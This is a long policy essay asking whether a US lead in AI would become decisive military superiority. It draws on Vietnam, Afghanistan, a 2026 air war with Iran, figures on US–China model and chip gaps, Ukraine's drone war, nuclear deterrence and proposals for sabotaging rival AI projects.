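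The American technological lead won battles in Vietnam. With helicopters and plentiful air support, American units rarely lost a large engagement, and in 1972 laser-guided bombs brought down bridges that had survived years of unguided bombing. The US Air Force also tried a form of automated targeting. It scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, and computers in Thailand turned the signals into targets for aircraft. The air force later reported more trucks destroyed or damaged than intelligence analysts thought North Vietnam had, but supplies kept reaching the South.

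The lead did not produce a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American forces. Those forces left in 1973, and Saigon fell in April 1975. According to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), a study of wars between very unequal sides, US defence secretary Robert McNamara believed by 1967 that enough force might make North Vietnam give up, but that it would mean something close to genocide.

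### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The American war in Afghanistan is a cleaner test, because no great power supplied the Taliban with modern weapons. The Taliban had hardly any aircraft, and its tanks were Soviet designs from around 1960. The United States had armed drones, satellite-guided bombs and night vision. For most of this equipment, the Taliban lagged by at least the 20 to 30 years in premise 1.

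The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, after the Taliban government refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. A few hundred American special forces soldiers and CIA officers joined Afghan militias and directed the air strikes. Kabul fell on 13 November, and the Taliban gave up Kandahar, its last stronghold, in early December. By then, about a dozen American service members had died.

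The technological lead, combined with local allies, decided that campaign as thoroughly as the one in 1991. Many people thought it had also decided the war. Harvard's Belfer Center, in its summary of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, lists Afghanistan as a war the United States won in a few months.

Taliban leaders regrouped in Pakistan and returned as guerrillas. Their most effective weapon was the roadside bomb, often made from fertiliser. By 2010 the United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, along with drones and camera balloons that watched roads and villages for days at a time. It had also begun to collect fingerprints and iris scans from much of the population. It could retake any town the Taliban seized, as it helped the Afghan army do in Kunduz in 2015, but it couldn't stop the Taliban from recruiting.

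In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan. The Taliban captured its first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later. The Afghan army and police, with 300,000 members on paper, mostly stopped fighting.

The casualty figures show that the technology protected American troops more than their Afghan allies. About 2,400 American service members died in the twenty years. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that roughly 51,000 Taliban and other insurgents died, and at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police. About one American service member died for every 20 insurgents, but the American side as a whole lost more people than the insurgents did.

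Supporters of premise 1 can fairly answer that the Taliban won only after the Americans had left, and could not hold a major city while American aircraft were overhead. The United States also achieved part of its original aim, since al-Qaeda never repeated an attack on the scale of September 2001. But it also wanted an Afghan government that could keep the Taliban out, and after twenty years its technological lead had not created one.

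### Who makes the losers comply?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered an explanation in a comment under Kokotajlo's 2020 list of future weapons. An enemy is a large number of people with different aims, who may or may not follow their leaders. Even after one side has won the fighting, someone has to make all these people do what the winner wants. Wentworth thought this could happen in three ways:

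1. **The winner destroys the enemy's ability to fight.** It then needs nobody's agreement. But whatever produced the enemy is still there, so the winner may have to fight again every few years.
2. **The enemy's own leaders surrender and enforce the terms.** This is only possible if the winner leaves them alive, in control and legitimate in the eyes of their followers.
3. **The winner rules directly.** It removes the old government, subdues the opposition group by group, and polices the country while it builds a new state.

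An enemy's own leaders can enforce a surrender, as they did in Japan in 1945, when the emperor told his forces to stop fighting and they obeyed. In Afghanistan, senior Taliban figures discussed surrendering in December 2001 in return for being left in peace, but the US government rejected an amnesty for their leader. Without a deal, the United States had to build a state. Nobody knows whether the Taliban figures would have kept such a deal.

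Wentworth concluded that the hard part of recent wars has been building stable nations, and that better guns and drones do little to help with that. But he thought personalised propaganda and near-total surveillance would help enormously, and an AI lead might well include both. Kokotajlo had predicted that an army with a 20-year lead in intelligence and command systems would make insurgency impossible wherever it ruled, because its cameras would track everything that moved.

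Afghanistan is some evidence against that prediction, but not much. The Americans had more video than their analysts could watch, and AI could now watch all of it. But knowing where people go is different from persuading them to serve in an army or obey a court. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Britain ruled India with about one Briton for every 2,000 Indians. Its army there consisted mostly of Indian soldiers, whom it trained and armed with modern rifles. Britain was therefore relying on an organisation that Indians would serve in, and had given up much of its advantage in weapons.

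Kokotajlo accepted most of this. He thought the claim that all modern wars are of the third kind went too far, since enemy leaders may still surrender and enforce the terms. He also thought that with very advanced AI, even wars of destruction could not be ruled out. A different commenter noted that the United States does not buy stealth bombers to fight the Taliban. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan, for instance, might be decided by ships and aircraft, with no hostile population for the Americans to govern.

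When asked about Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, Kokotajlo gave two reasons for doubting that a lead in years was a useful way to describe them. First, they were a different kind of war, more about winning people over than destroying things. Second, a superpower backed the insurgents in each war, so although they were behind in most technologies, they were up to date in some of the most important ones.

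His point about backers fits the two wars he was asked about. North Vietnam had Soviet air defences, and the Afghans who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s had American anti-aircraft missiles. The point doesn't fit the American war in Afghanistan, where the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan but few modern weapons. The reply about different kinds of war covers that case, but it limits premise 1 to wars in which destroying the enemy's forces is enough to achieve the winner's aims. An advocate of racing then has to show that a war over AI supremacy would be one of them.

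### How often the weaker side wins

Three wars are too few to show a pattern. Arreguín-Toft studied all the highly unequal wars since 1800 in a standard data set. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's score, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included a war if the halved score was at least five times the weaker side's.

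Arreguín-Toft's book, which has the same title as the article, carries the count forward to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of 200 wars, but its share fell in every half-century:

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

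The last row is a split of 22 wars to 21, so a single war decides which side is ahead, and with so few cases the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points. The article also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense if the question is whether the stronger side achieved its aims, but some of the weaker side's "wins" may have been draws. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall of almost 40 points.

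The figures are weaker evidence about technology, because Arreguín-Toft's measure counts people and leaves out their weapons, which he treats as multiplying or dividing power. The stronger side was probably also the more advanced one in most of these wars, and nothing suggests that the gap in weapons was narrower in 1970 than in 1870. If so, large technological leads have become less reliable for winning wars. One explanation he considers is that modern small arms spread to poorer countries and made conquest and occupation too expensive. In that case, the weaker side had caught up in the weapons it needed most while falling further behind in the rest.

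Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks its will to fight, for example through guerrilla warfare or by targeting civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time, and the wars lasted 2.7 years on average. When the approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the average rose to 4.9 years. A long war hurts the stronger side because its public and leaders expected a quick victory.

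Superpower help is not the only reason guerrillas win. Even when the weaker side got no outside support, it was three times as likely to win if the two sides' approaches differed than if they were the same.

However, strategy explains only a small part of the trend. The share of wars with differing approaches rose from 5.9 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent after 1950. Given the win rates above, that change should have lowered the stronger side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by more than six times that much. Arreguín-Toft also had to use judgment to classify each war. Vietnam included several combinations of strategies, and he classified it by the one he thought decisive, a direct attack against guerrillas. He acknowledges that data are missing for many colonial and civil wars and that the statistics can show only a correlation.

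Guerrilla warfare does not guarantee victory either. Balcells and Kalyvas compared types of civil war in *Does Warfare Matter?* and found that governments tend to win guerrilla wars, although these last longer and harm more civilians. Rebels do better when they can field a conventional army.

### Can advanced equipment make an army worse at this?

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that modern equipment has made armies worse at defeating insurgents. Nineteenth-century soldiers walked and lived off the land, so they dealt with local people every day and learned who was who. Soldiers in vehicles get their supplies from the rear and have less contact with local people, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians and to reward or punish the right people. Their mistakes then create more insurgents.

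Lyall and Wilson tested this on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, measuring mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one with many vehicles and one mostly on foot, and found that the division on foot learned more about its area and did better.

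Armies became mechanised in the same decades in which nationalism spread and empires became harder to hold, and statistical controls may not separate the effects of these changes. Later studies have also questioned part of the mechanism. If vehicles leave soldiers poorly informed, mechanised armies should kill more civilians by mistake. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American armoured units were associated with lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot or in lighter vehicles, perhaps because a crew behind armour has more time to decide whether to shoot. Both studies concern civilian deaths and do not test whether mechanised armies lose.

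If Lyall and Wilson are right, replacing patrols with drones and robots would take the process they describe one step further. But AI might also ease the shortage of information they identify, since militaries mostly use it to provide information.

### The air war against Iran

The most recent test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and stop the country from getting a nuclear weapon, and he urged Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended. The two sides agreed on 7 April to a ceasefire that took effect the next day.

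US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the American campaign, said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 by the ceasefire. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools were sorting through huge amounts of data in seconds, and that people still made the final decision on what to hit. American press reports identified the main tool as the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to suggest and rank targets. Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

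The number of strikes doesn't measure how much difference AI made. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before such tools existed, American and allied aircraft hit nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month. One target can contain several aim points, so the two campaigns are hard to compare, but a very fast air campaign was clearly possible without AI. AI may have done more to reduce the analysts and planning time needed than to increase the number of bombs dropped.

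Fast targeting is dangerous if the data are wrong. On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to press accounts of a preliminary US military inquiry, American forces were probably responsible and had relied on old data that still showed the building as part of the base. Outdated data are dangerous whether a person or a program picks the target, but a system that passes on hundreds of targets a day leaves less time to check each one.

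Losses in the war were extremely one-sided. It had killed thousands of people by June, most of them in Iran and Lebanon, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz, sending oil prices tumbling* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026). Thirteen American service members had died by the April ceasefire. Iranian missiles and drones hit American bases in several Gulf states and destroyed aircraft on the ground. Iran also shot down an American F-15E fighter over its territory, and Kuwaiti air defences brought down three more by mistake.

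The technological lead gave the United States and Israel control of most of Iran's airspace and let them destroy much of what they aimed at, but it did not get them a new government in Iran. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guards kept control of the forces that mattered most in the following months. The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 11* reports that in April, a day after Trump announced that Iran would hand over its nuclear material, Iran's foreign ministry denied that the country had ever considered sending its enriched uranium to the United States. The June agreement left the nuclear programme to later talks.

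### Interceptions and the Strait of Hormuz

Before this war, Aschenbrenner cited Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as an example of what a technological lead can do in defence. The Israeli military reported that Israel and its partners intercepted "99%" of more than 300 drones and missiles. The attack did very little damage, but the 99% figure combines slow drones, which are easy to shoot down, with about 120 ballistic missiles, a few of which hit an Israeli air base. Israel also had days of warning and help from American, British, French and Jordanian forces.

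In 2026 Iran attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a target that air defences protected much less well. Before the war, ships could freely use this narrow channel along Iran's coast, and about one-fifth of the world's oil supplies passed through it. By early April, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Confirms Two-Week Ceasefire and a Limited Opening of Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards were running a toll lane between two Iranian islands and attacking ships that took other routes. At least 35 foreign merchant ships had paid the toll.

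Eight months later the strait was still largely shut. A Revolutionary Guard commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent. He had reason to exaggerate, but nobody disputes that the fall was large. Surprisingly few attacks caused it. The British navy counted at least 17 across the region in November, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The Washington Institute, an American research centre, counted 33, according to *بزشكيان يتحدث عن الحل السلمي.. إيران تتمسك بالشروط السبعة* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

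Even the higher number is less than 1 percent of a normal month's traffic. An air base can keep working when a few missiles out of a hundred get through, but shipowners and insurers, with crews and cargoes worth many millions at risk, may stay away at the same odds. The same technological lead can therefore be enough to protect a country from bombardment but too small to keep a trade route open. Iran was far behind the United States overall, but it had many mines, drones and missiles, and a coastline along the route. This resembles Kokotajlo's description of insurgents who are up to date in the weapons that matter, except that Iran built most of these weapons itself.

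### Two agreements and a blockade

Iran still had a government that could sign an agreement, so Wentworth's second kind of outcome was possible. On 17 April Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, declared the strait fully open to commercial ships. A news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards criticised the announcement the same day, and by the next morning Iran had closed the strait again. The war may have left nobody in Tehran with enough authority to make the armed forces comply. Both governments may also have been bargaining, since Iran's radio message to ships blamed the United States for breaking its commitments, and Trump had just said that the American naval blockade would continue.

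A second attempt in June went further, and the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. On 18 June the United States said it had lifted the blockade while oil tankers sailed through the strait, as The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reports. A week later a projectile hit a cargo ship. According to The Indian Express' *US and Iran ‘stand down’ on strikes* (2026), American forces bombed Iranian targets in response, and Iran fired missiles and drones at American installations in Kuwait and Bahrain. A US official said no Americans were hurt and damage to the installations was minor. The two sides stopped after a few days, but the episode hurt the United States politically. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its promise to protect them.

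The 17 August deadline for a final agreement passed without one. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), Trump had lost interest in the original terms by late August and preferred economic pressure. The United States again blockaded Iranian ports, and its navy escorted some tankers through the strait.

On 4 December 2026 Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. Trump has said he no longer needs a deal, because the blockade is enough to keep Iran in check. By 4 December the US military had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships. The US Treasury says Iran has loaded no oil onto tankers since 25 August, and one of its officials called the attacks on shipping a desperate reaction. Araghchi said on 5 December that talks were still possible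 if the United States was serious.

The American position may yet prove the stronger one, and the war tests only part of the argument for racing. The United States used aircraft, missiles and ships, and did not try to occupy Iran. Its AI tools worked with weapons designed years earlier, so the war provides little evidence about the weapons that a century of accelerated research might produce, which could include a cheap way to clear mines and stop every drone. With the lead it had, the United States destroyed thousands of targets in under six weeks. It then spent eight months trying to reopen a strait that had closed during the war.

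## The American lead over China in AI and what it could become in weapons

The United States took decades to build the lead it had over Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026. Premise 2 is that AI could turn a head start of a year or two into a lead of that size. The American head start in AI models is shorter than a year by most measures, but the lead in the chips that run them is much larger.

### Models: four to nine months

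The usual way to measure the gap is to count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model it equals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models released since 2023 on an index that combines many tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Trump's estimate of 12 to 18 months is near or above the top of that range.

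Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can prepare models for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions leak into training data. CAISI also committed to its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is better.

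Some of the smallest estimates are percentages, which don't translate into months. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure comes from a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, and the best American and Chinese models had 1,503 and 1,464 points. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage difference in scores means very little. A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 percent, in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, also comes from a single benchmark.

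The date matters too, because the gap shrinks on the day of a Chinese release and grows with the next American one. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Kimi K3 then ranked third in the world. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

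For military purposes, the cyber results are probably the most relevant. Most of them compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to 10 through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and rated it significantly below the newest leading models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

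Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a general gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, thinks export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months. All these figures concern released models, so unreleased ones could make the real gap larger or smaller.

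### Chips: nine to one, and growing

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and the American company Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips that year, and projects a fall to 2 percent in 2027.

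Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has more computing power than these production figures suggest, because it has also bought and smuggled foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's total, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In *Can the US Afford to Pace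 the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one and considers it far more important than a few months' lead in models.

### What the two armed forces have

Neither measure shows what soldiers can use. The American military's most prominent AI system is Maven, the targeting software used in the Iran war, which had more than 20,000 users by 2025. Other programmes have moved more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, but at the deadline it had only hundreds.

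Outsiders know China's military AI mostly from tenders, patents and parades. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts related to AI in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's software, and a parade in Beijing that September included uncrewed aircraft and submarines. It is hard to tell how many of these systems ordinary units have or how well they work. China hasn't fought a war since 1979, and the United States clearly has more experience of using AI in combat, but outsiders can only guess at the size of the American lead in fielded equipment.

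### From months to years

The earlier formula for the capability lag, *m* × *L*, assumed that the rival's weapons were already *L* years behind when AI began to speed up research. Suppose instead that the two countries start level. AI multiplies the pace of the leader's weapons research by *m*, and does the same for the rival *L* years later. By then the leader has made *m* × *L* years of ordinary progress and the rival has made *L*. The gap is

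(*m* − 1) × *L*

and it stays that size afterwards, because both sides now move at the same pace. The table gives the gap in years of ordinary progress.

| Head start | Research 2 times as fast | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 7 months | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 9 months | 0.8 | 3 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 27 months | 2.3 | 9 | 20 |

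If research went ten times as fast, a country would need a head start of about 2.2 years to open a 20-year gap. That is longer than Trump's estimate and almost four times the seven months that Epoch AI measured. With a seven-month head start, research would have to go about 35 times as fast. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* recently asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Under these assumptions about research speed, the present lead in models is much too short to produce a Gulf War-sized advantage in weapons, even with another two or three months added.

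A scenario in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, shows where the formula can mislead. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy would still be completing its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and the science of finding them would already be 50 years beyond what anyone had expected at the end of the boats' service.

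If China's research on sensors sped up seven months after America's, its sensors would be only about five years behind. But both countries' submarines would date from before the speed-up, and the new sensors would gain ten years' worth of progress on them every year. Even a short head start might therefore be dangerous where one side can improve its equipment quickly and the other side's takes decades to replace. However, both countries' submarines would be vulnerable, and the leader would have only seven months before its rival's sensors reached the same standard.

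### The parts of research that AI can't hurry

Progress in sensing could speed up tenfold without the same happening in engines or explosives. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has advanced fastest on problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics and science. Software, signal processing and the search for security flaws fit that description well. But a new missile still needs test flights and a new submarine still needs sea trials, which take about as long as before.

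The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI does a share *f* of the work *m* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*m*) times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold. The project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and a head start of 18 months produces a gap of about four years, instead of the 13.5 years it would produce if AI sped up all the work tenfold. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before.

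Advocates of racing can reply that simulations would replace many tests and that robots would run the rest around the clock. They may be right about drones and sensors. This is harder to believe for weapons that must work the first time against an enemy that is hiding what it knows. The V-22 shows what can happen when a programme skips tests.

### Factories give the rival warning

Factories also have to turn a lead in designs into weapons, which can take years. The Pentagon chose the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Expanding an existing production line can be slow too. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its annual output of Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who expect a small advantage in AI models to produce military domination rarely account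 for manufacturing, minerals and logistics. China supplies many of the rare earths in guided missiles and drones, and can restrict their export.

If both sides need the same time to build weapons, the delay postpones the eventual gap but doesn't shrink it. Suppose American weapons research speeds up in January 2030, Chinese research follows in August, and each country takes five years to get from a design to equipped units. The first American weapons from the faster research would reach troops in January 2035. The gap between the two countries' fielded weapons would reach the full five years that August, when the first Chinese weapons from faster research arrived.

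China would have had most of those five years to notice. Satellites can photograph new factories and test ranges, and suppliers and budgets provide other clues. In that time China could copy the weapons, look for countermeasures, build more nuclear missiles or attack. For premise 2 to produce a sudden and decisive lead, the leader would need factories that work about as fast as its laboratories. Aschenbrenner does predict robot factories, but somebody has to build those first, and they would be visible too.

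Software is the exception because a military can send a new targeting program or cyber weapon to its units within days, and the rival may not learn of it until it has done damage. A lead in AI models could therefore become a nearly equal lead in cyber operations, which makes the six- or seven-month lead in Barry's comparison more worrying there than it would be for aircraft.

### Can the leader keep its methods to itself?

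The formula takes *L* as fixed, but a rival can shorten it by copying. Some copying happens openly, when companies publish methods or engineers change employers. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a large scale. Companies also commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps a laggard catch up but doesn't put it ahead, and it would not work on a military model that outsiders can't query.

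Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would be more serious. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can steal the weights or the methods behind them, and thinks the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. If such a theft happened, *L* could suddenly fall from seven months to almost nothing. Slowing down would then have a military advantage, because it would give companies time to secure their weights and methods.

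A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and here the argument for racing is much better than the lead in models suggests. The formula assumes that the rival's research eventually goes as fast as the leader's. If the rival only reaches a speed-up of *r*, less than *m*, the gap after *T* years is

(*m* − *r*) × *T* + (*r* − 1) × *L*

and it keeps growing. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its AI research 1.9 times as fast. Suppose, more speculatively, that the same ratio held for weapons, with a tenfold speed-up in the United States and one of 5.3 in China. Starting with a seven-month head start, the gap would reach 20 years in a little under four years.

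Parrack's figure is for AI research, which depends on computing power far more than a missile programme does, so four years is probably too short. But the figure means that a lead in chips could make premise 2 true even if Chinese models were only months behind. It also changes what follows from the premise, because a country with nine times the computing power can run its AI research below full speed and still keep pace. Parrack therefore concludes that the United States has room to slow down.

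### Ukraine's drones

Small drones are the best test of how long a lead lasts when production is quick. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022 and, according to its government, 2.2 million in 2024. President Putin said Russia's forces received 1.5 million that year. Many were first-person-view drones costing a few hundred dollars each, which a pilot steers into a target through a video link. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukrainian officials attributed about 70 percent of casualties on both sides to them.

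Hardly any advantage lasted long in the war in Ukraine. In the first weeks, Turkish Bayraktar drones destroyed Russian columns, but they mostly disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. Guided American artillery shells hit their targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had reduced that to 6 percent, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress. Jamming also stopped many small drones, so in 2024 Russia began to fly some of its drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. Ukraine was doing the same within months.

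AI entered this contest as another way to counter jamming. Software on the drone locks on to a target and steers the last few hundred metres without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that it could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The software runs on a cheap chip, and both armies were pursuing it.

Inventing a weapon first has not ensured an advantage either. Iran designed the Shahed attack drone, Russia bought it in 2022 and then built it in far greater numbers, and by 2025 the United States had made its own copy. In 2025, the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year, a small fraction of what Ukraine made. Weapons that a country can field within months tend to be simple enough for its enemies to copy just as quickly. Weapons that might stay exclusive for a long time, such as a new kind of submarine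 sensor, mostly take years to build.

### Could a lead disarm a nuclear rival?

Against China or Russia, a decisive lead would have to overcome second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker. Aschenbrenner suggests hunting for submarines and launchers and building interceptors. The leading country could also try to block the order to fire. AI could plausibly help with all three by searching sonar and satellite data for faint signals, telling warheads from decoys, and looking for weaknesses in command networks. Daryl Press, one of Biddle's critics, and Keir Lieber argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

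The difficulty is that the attacker must destroy every launcher. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 percent. To have even odds of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance against each one.

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds, but how much depends on its quality. America's system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in somewhat more than half of its tests. If it stopped 57 percent of the missiles from those surviving launchers, the chance that none got through would be about 11 percent. If it stopped 95 percent, the chance would rise to 78 percent. Even then, the attacker would have a more than one-in-five chance of losing at least one city, and probably several, since one missile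 can carry many warheads.

These calculations assume that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. But one unexpected decoy could save dozens of launchers, or one successful attack on the command system could disable all of them, and a leader could not find out in advance which would happen. This uncertainty is political scientist James Fearon's main point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that even AI as capable as people at most tasks would make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker can't rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

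The Gulf War supports Fearon's argument. Coalition aircraft carried out about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces, but in its postwar survey the US Air Force could not confirm that these strikes had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are far better now, and AI can examine many more images than human analysts can. But Iraq's launchers carried conventional warheads, so failing to find them did the coalition relatively little harm. Missing even one nuclear-armed launcher could be catastrophic.

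Fearon's argument relies on the defender having time to respond. It seems right for a lead of five or ten years, but it is weaker for an extreme lead, such as 50 years in sensing, which might not leave much time. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and was adding to them quickly, which is one of the cheaper ways to counter better American sensors and interceptors.

Governments could fear a disarming strike even if it would not work. In the same volume, Karl Mueller (not the Mueller who wrote on the Gulf War) argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI could matter more than the truth. A government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack first, even if it was wrong.

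### Sabotage before the lead matures

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to make such fears stabilising. They propose that states deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think this already describes the situation, because no great power would stand by while a rival acquired the means to dominate it or lost control of a system that could endanger everyone. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally bomb the sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on what would provoke each step and building large data centres away from cities.

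A small lead makes sabotage tempting. If the leader is seven months ahead, an attack that delays it by seven months erases its lead. The leader may also have more to lose at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter as nuclear weapons do. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run will produce superintelligence, so the state that is behind might act too early or too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in 2025 that a state could see too little of its rival's progress and could not be confident that sabotage would do lasting damage. The leader could rebuild, perhaps quickly if it had a large advantage in chips, and it could also spread the work over many hidden sites.

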